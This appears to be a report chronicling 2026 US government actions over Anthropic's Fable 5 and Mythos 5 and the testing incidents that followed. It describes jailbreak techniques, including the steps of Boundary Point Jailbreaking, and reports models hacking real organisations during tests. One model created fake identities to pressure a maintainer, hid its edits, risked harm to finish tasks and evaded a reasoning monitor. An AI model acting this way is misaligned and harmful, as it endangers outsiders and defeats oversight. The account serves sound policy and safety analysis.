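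After the suspension, the framework seemed less voluntary to developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the executive order's pathway. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime", which the administration had chosen not to create in the executive order.

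Allied countries had no warning either. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy also quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Another export-control letter would not cut off customers who take that advice, but no developer would be able to monitor their use of the models.

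## The terms on which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned, late June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned through negotiation, without a licence or a court ruling. Over 18 days, Anthropic reviewed the reported bypass with officials, built a safeguard against it and made promises to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls he had imposed on June 12.

Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Dario Amodei, whose calls with the administration had gone badly on June 12, kept a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks said reduced friction.

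### The joint review

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report and the evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of the settlement. Anthropic also checked whether less capable models could do the same things.

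| Result in Amazon's report | Other models that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Finding the vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrating the one exploit | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Lutnick's June 12 letter had named foreign military intelligence as the risk, but Chinese spies would hardly need an American model to find flaws that a Chinese one could find.

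The comparison has gaps, though. Anthropic ran it and did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how much code each had to search. Finding a flaw again is easier than finding it the first time, because a tester who knows where the flaw is can point the model at the right file. The tests also covered only the flaws that Amazon had found, so they can't show what the models would have found in other software with the same prompts.

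Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the report for Anthropic, thought the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. She described finding, fixing and testing as a loop that defenders run every day, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier against Amazon's technique anyway, which changed how Fable 5's safeguards worked.

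Cybersecurity requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, in between. A classifier set to block only the ambiguous and harmful requests would let some of them through by mistake, so Anthropic's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra zone the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

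The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Someone who tricks the classifier into allowing a check for a well-known type of bug gets past the safeguard but learns little that a free scanner wouldn't show. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, are worse, and universal jailbreaks are the worst. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, including Amazon's, as minor.

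The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, and a determined attacker can try more than once. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic answers that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts are also recorded in the 30 days of stored traffic, so an investigator who learns of a new jailbreak can look for people who used it earlier. Anthropic said it would log all human access to the data, use the data only for safety purposes and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It said investigators can keep records related to a safety investigation for longer.

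Anthropic's account of the review does not include results from any search of the stored traffic for other people using Amazon's technique, although officials may have received any such results privately.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how much more often. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards for hacking, biology and distillation were together triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

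Anthropic relaxed the rules with its next version, Fable 5.1, about two months after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. One reason was that the safeguards now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The government had suspended Fable 5 over a June bypass that mostly involved looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say whether officials had agreed to the change. The change fits the company's view that the bypass was minor, but other companies' models had also improved by then. In July, Kues had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find the WordPress flaws.

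CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that praise covers the old safeguards, the Commerce Department's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose reported failure had led the department to restrict the models. CAISI may have reached this view only after June 12, or officials may have had other worries, such as the suspected access by a China-linked group. CAISI's own account would help settle this, but only Anthropic's summary is public.

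### Mythos 5 returns first

On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their joint efforts had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". These partners were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. About 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Project Glasswing earlier that month.

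The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown. A partner such as a power company therefore did not have to check the immigration status of every engineer who used the model, and Anthropic's foreign staff could work on Mythos 5 again.

Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 was released first, although it had fewer safeguards. It had a short list of known users, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and officials apparently trusted the list more than the classifiers.

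### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday, June 30. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen since June 12, but he did not explain how much of the change came from the new classifier and how much from Anthropic's promises. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day and was due to return to the cloud companies' services later.

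In his letter to Brown, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, "among other things", to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. DW, drawing on a Reuters report, adds that the company would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. "Among other things" suggests that there were further promises, which may or may not be the ones that Anthropic published the same day:

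| Subject | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the government's testers | Who decides which models qualify, and how early access begins |
| Jailbreaks and misuse | To investigate significant cases quickly, notify the government, let it test new safeguards and show it threat reports before publication | What counts as significant, how quickly, and which agency |
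| Research | Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research | How much computing power, and for how long |
| Industry standard | To work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation | Who writes it, and by when |

Anthropic also agreed to take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had created.

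The promise to report misuse matters most for monitoring after release. It goes further than California's law and the published descriptions of CAISI's testing agreements, because it covers patterns of misuse even if nobody has died and no network has failed. Officials who see a threat report before publication may also be able to warn victims, or watch the hackers, before the hackers learn that Anthropic has found them.

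But Anthropic decides what to report. The European Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas "quickly" sets no fixed deadline. The government can test a new classifier itself, but it would need the usage records to check whether Anthropic has reported every significant case of misuse, and the company did not promise to hand them over. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reports on a survey of national security practitioners that points to the same weakness across the industry.

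The published terms include no penalty and no end date. The government's obvious sanction is another export-control letter, which would take effect immediately. This threat is strong but clumsy, because Lutnick would have to decide whether a late report or a missing document justified taking a model away from its users.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious the June bypass was, and the industry had no common scale for judging it. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with other members of Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

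An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public models? The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** How many kinds of target or task does it work on? A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
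- **Ease of weaponisation:** How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can attackers get hold of it? A public technique gets full marks. One that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

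The table applies the scale to Amazon's report, using Anthropic's test results, and to an imaginary jailbreak that unlocks all of Fable 5's hacking abilities with a single prompt posted online.

| | Amazon's report | Universal jailbreak, posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, since weaker public models produced the same results | 4, since attackers get exploits that no other public model can write |
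| Breadth | Not scored | Highest: exploits, malware and movement through networks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Highest: works the first time |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest: anyone can copy it |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

If the person who found the universal jailbreak had told only Anthropic, discoverability would drop to 0 and the level might drop too. The danger would then depend on how long the jailbreak stayed secret.

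An official could dispute the capability gain score of zero for Amazon's report. Anthropic tested the flaws in the report, but attackers could use the same prompts on harder targets. If the prompts had led Fable 5 to even one serious flaw that other models couldn't find, capability gain would have been above zero and the other three scores would have counted. Moussouris described the prompts as ordinary requests, which suggests that they were easy to use. A fair assessment would therefore need to include tests of the technique on difficult code. Anthropic stated that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but did not describe such a test.

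Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it also means that as more companies release strong models, jailbreaks of each model will tend to score lower even though attackers have better tools.

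A universal jailbreak is a realistic worry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank. Before Fable 5's launch, AISI found a jailbreak within hours that worked for single questions, and within days it had extended this to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic described the result as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

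That February, UK AISI had developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that works even on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, then garbles them until some get through. The attacker measures the share that gets through, then removes the garbling a little at a time while changing the text of the attack to keep that share up. By the end, the prompts read normally and the model answers them. The attack takes many attempts, so a developer that stores traffic has a chance to notice it.

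CNAS proposed its own scale on June 26. Three of its four measures resemble Anthropic's: universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how widely the technique could spread. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or long independent work. Depth is particularly relevant to hacking because a real attack takes many steps. Amazon's report would probably rate low on this scale too, since CNAS treats abilities that are already available as less severe.

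The larger difference is who scores each jailbreak. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Anthropic's draft doesn't assign the job to anyone outside the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to researchers but dispute how severe their findings are and set their own timetable for fixes. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. If developers do the scoring themselves, a common scale would let both sides describe severity in the same terms but would not resolve their disputes over it.

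Anthropic says it will begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one already being used to devastate power grids or banks. It has not proposed a severity level at which a government should suspend a model, although that decision caused the trouble in June.

In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. There is no public sign that a government has adopted it. Anthropic seems to use similar terms, since it announced that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1.

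### Negotiation as a way to settle a concern

Eighteen days is quick for a dispute with a government over a new technology. By the end, Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, a government body had tested the fix, and officials had gained a promise of future warnings. Formal licensing might have taken longer, particularly under a presumption of denial.

Other developers would struggle to do what Anthropic did. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion, had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, and could offer staff and computing power to the government. A small company whose only product had just gone offline might not survive 18 days of talks. It also could not learn from Anthropic's case what to offer, because Lutnick never published the standard Anthropic had met. Customers and the foreign partners in Project Glasswing had no formal part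 in the talks, although the outcome determined who could use the models.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that US approval of advanced models "lacks a set process" and advised businesses to plan for losing access to models without notice. Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable approach, in which the Commerce Department would identify the technical features that worry it and publish them as an export control on every developer, so that companies could check a model before launch. That would come close to the licensing scheme the administration had said it didn't want, and the department would still have to show that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Anthropic also called for binding rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

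The informal approach spread to OpenAI. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI said that at the administration's request it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Anthropic kept consulting officials about access after the licence requirement ended. Project Glasswing had included organisations from more than 15 countries before the shutdown, but only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out about two months after the settlement. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to give access to more partners in the US and abroad.

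## Models that reached real systems during tests, and how authorities found out, July to October 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, some of them unreleased, attacked outside organisations while trying to solve cybersecurity exercises, though nobody had told them to. Testers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards for such exercises. The first incident laws, and the promises Anthropic made in June, mostly concern what customers do with a model rather than what it does in tests.

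### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an autonomous AI agent that got into part of the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had already told law enforcement, but it did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one.

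During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

According to OpenAI (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise to July 11–13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, concluded that its models were probably the intruders, and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had.

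OpenAI responded quickly, within one or two days, once it had noticed something. But agents in its research environment had already got onto the internet without permission by May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time. The activity that led to Hugging Face began on July 8. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals.

The July announcement and its updates do not mention telling any government agency. They report that the models had also used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services, whose owners OpenAI was notifying. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion. It also asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess how the models had behaved. Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and Fortune (2026)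 described significant pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to publish more of its own findings.

### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three occurred in tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public learned of the incidents on July 30.

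Anthropic considered the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most serious, because the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The earliest incident happened in April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

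In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a further set of tests with internet access. They included an attack that the review had missed, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the attack in September. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its contract with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

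Milder cases came to light in late September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test submitted 20 real visa applications on the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. In July, a Claude model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

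Anthropic notified the State Department on October 8, and the next day it published a report that did not identify the affected systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department had processed none of the applications. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip in early October and criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

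Meta has published the least about its incident. On August 5 it disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an unnamed outside organisation during another test that involved Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

Two days later Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, published by her office (2026), she asked when Meta detected the attack, when it told the victim, and whether it had notified any federal agency, all of which an incident report would normally include. She requested answers by September 7.

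### The UK AI Security Institute's own test

In the British case, a public authority ran the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

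The most serious incident was an attempt by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The model researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Mythos 5 also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on an alert person.

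On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because the test had no live monitoring of its own. By then, the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. Before publishing its account on August 4, the institute notified GitHub, the platform that hosts the open-source project. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an outside review by METR.

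The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so no containment had failed. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means, which may have pushed the models towards more drastic ones. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

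A comparison of the two models is tempting. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |

These runs were not independent, though, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort and some later agents continued an earlier agent's work. A single unlucky run could therefore explain much of the gap.

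The institute stressed that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. This offers limited reassurance about Mythos 5, because its approved partners also run it without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. Anthropic was still writing rules for how those partners should contain and monitor the model.

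The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It will also introduce finer network controls to limit what an agent can reach, and live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. It is adding checks that each exercise can be solved in the intended way. By August it had searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

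Anthropic's view of the case changed during August. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of the month, it blamed both its own incidents and the British one partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' behaviour.

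On October 23 the AI Security Institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 tried to get its code into the open-source project and draws broader lessons from the attempt.

### Delays and deadlines

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
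| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two it could reach | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Date not disclosed | September |
| UK AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub by August 4 | August 4 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | August 5 |
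| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October 9 |

Two reporting deadlines were in force that summer, both counted from discovery. The European Code of Practice allowed five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California allowed 15 days for a critical safety incident. If OpenAI had owed a report under the Code, it would have been due on July 25, five days after the company connected its models to the attack. Anthropic's would have been due on July 29, one day before its public statement. Both companies published statements well within 15 days. A public statement is not a report to a regulator, but the companies may also have sent confidential reports.

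The long delays came before discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January attack and about four to discover the first visa application. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten these delays, and a developer that never searches its old transcripts would have nothing to report. In July, a competitor's public statement prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts.

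### Whether the law required a report

Probably none of these events was reportable in California. The state's law covers models that a developer uses only internally, so unreleased models were not exempt, but the harm fell below the law's threshold, as state officials had concluded about Hugging Face. Nobody died or was hurt, and no incident came close to the definition of a catastrophic risk. The remaining category of reportable incident requires a model to deceive its own developer to get around controls. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four hacking cases, and in the British test Mythos 5 deceived strangers on GitHub rather than its developer. Too little is known about Meta's case to be sure.

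It is less clear whether the European rules covered these incidents. The Code's duty to monitor begins when a model goes on the market, which excludes OpenAI's research prototype and Anthropic's internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 are commercial models, but Anthropic runs these tests before release, so even Opus 4.7 may not have been on sale when it attacked. The AI Act's list of serious harms also omits data theft. The Opus 4.7 case might still qualify, because a regulator could argue that the model infringed people's rights or seriously harmed property when it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Meta had refused to sign the Code, so the five-day deadline did not bind it in any case.

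Congress's first response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced on July 23, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". All the summer's hacks happened during structured testing, so the bill would not have required reports of them. The draft was dated July 13, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the attack.

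On October 9, after the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". They cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but named no law. Curi and colleagues note that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear.

In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance with a much lower threshold than California's. It covers a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. Actions that an attacker causes, for example with a jailbreak, fall into a separate category. According to Hoefer, the guidance also defines near misses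 and opens channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

The visa applications fit this definition well. The British case fits it less well, because the institute had allowed internet access and set few explicit limits for Mythos 5 to break. An agency that wants to hear about such cases would need a definition that also covers harmful actions nobody had thought to forbid.

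### Faulty tests or faulty models

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments rather than models outsmarting the people in charge of them. He argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the faults, and suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system. He thinks safety does not depend on whether Mythos and its successors lived up to the hype. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) make a similar case in *EFF to Lawmakers*, urging lawmakers to base any rules on established security practice.

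Much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic believes its four hacking incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check the configuration before every test, and monitor continuously, all of which are familiar practices in security engineering. Compulsory reporting would also have spread the lesson sooner. If Irregular or Anthropic had discovered and reported the January case promptly, the later tests might have been fixed before anyone ran them.

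Anthropic first took much the same view. On July 30 it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of a simulation.

By September Anthropic had largely withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going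 outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

The British case is the strongest reply to Thallam, because the test was never meant to run in a perfectly sealed environment. Many useful agents need the internet, so their developers can't prevent harm just by disconnecting them. The visa applications support the same reply. Anthropic had written in September that the behaviour in its hacking incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But filling in a form is an ordinary task, and a model still went from the practice version to the real one, though the consequences were far milder.

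Thallam is probably right about prevention in most of these cases, but an incident report that covered only the faulty setup would have missed what Anthropic learned from its experiments, which required complete transcripts and access to the models. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The October federal guidance recommends preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes, but it is voluntary. The argument was still unresolved in Congress in December, when House Democrats signalled investigations and new rules and Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

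Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

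## The US review framework and the bills that would replace it, August to December 2026

On August 4, 2026, leading AI companies met officials in Washington to discuss how the government would review their most capable models before release. Executive Order 14409 had given officials until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for these reviews. The White House presented one to the companies but decided not to publish it. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would instead create a regulator with legal powers.

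### From single cases to a framework

Officials had been reviewing models one at a time since June. Anthropic's case began after Fable 5 was on sale, while OpenAI's began before the launch of GPT-5.6, a new family of models in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the models to a preview for a small group of trusted partners. It released them to the public on July 9, 13 days after announcing the restriction. In a third case, reported by Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

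A preview disrupts customers much less than a recall. Nobody outside the preview had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet, so the wait left no business without a tool it depended on, though it cost OpenAI some sales. OpenAI also gave officials the partners' names, so for 13 days the government knew which organisations had the model. Once anyone could sign up, that list was of little use for monitoring.

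*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) describes these cases as an ad hoc review regime that the White House gradually formalised. By late July, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reading a draft of the framework.

### The unpublished terms

The framework is unpublished, so accounts of its terms come from people who know what officials told the companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers models that have private weights, have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the officials' briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

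What counts as "state of the art" changes as models improve. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at writing exploits. A model that only matches it a year later may be unremarkable, and its developer could argue that the framework doesn't apply, even though the model would be just as useful to a thief as Mythos Preview was in April 2026.

A developer can hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch-ready as possible. That lets reviewers test nearly the same model and safeguards that customers will get. This is sensible, because UK AISI's first test of Mythos Preview underestimated what the version partners were using could do. But if reviewers find a problem in the fourth week, the developer must either rush a fix or postpone the launch.

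A mix of administration officials conducts the review, so a developer that disagrees with the result may not know which agency to argue with. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who gets access. Axios, as quoted by Nolan, reports that the company's own employees also have limited access. Nolan notes that this may restrict a developer's use of its own unreleased model, an issue earlier proposals had mostly ignored.

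The restriction would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, though. One of the two models in that attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the 30-day window would never have applied to it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

All of the reported terms apply before release. The access logs show who handled the model during the review but don't cover how customers use it later. After launch, officials have to rely on other arrangements, such as CAISI's testing agreements and the promises Anthropic made in June.

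The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that told companies in October to disclose incidents, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the auditors keep working after a model's release and can read usage records, they could check whether a company reports the misuse it finds.

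OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a month after the White House meeting. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes it as much more capable than earlier models but also harder to monitor, and reports that it left some OpenAI employees "deeply concerned". Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether being hard to monitor counts against a model in a review. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The executive order, however, disclaims any mandatory licensing.

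The White House has not clearly explained the secrecy. Forlini suggests the reason may be national security or a wish to avoid input from outside experts. The executive order allows officials to classify the benchmarking process. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But this argument doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, because officials could publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and how a company can contest the result without revealing the test questions.

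Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think-tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Smaller companies had a more practical worry, because a developer that wasn't there when officials discussed the framework can't easily prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended on August 4, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of firms were in the room for that discussion.

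### Models that anyone can download

According to the accounts Nolan collected, the framework does not cover open-weight models, including the ones that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

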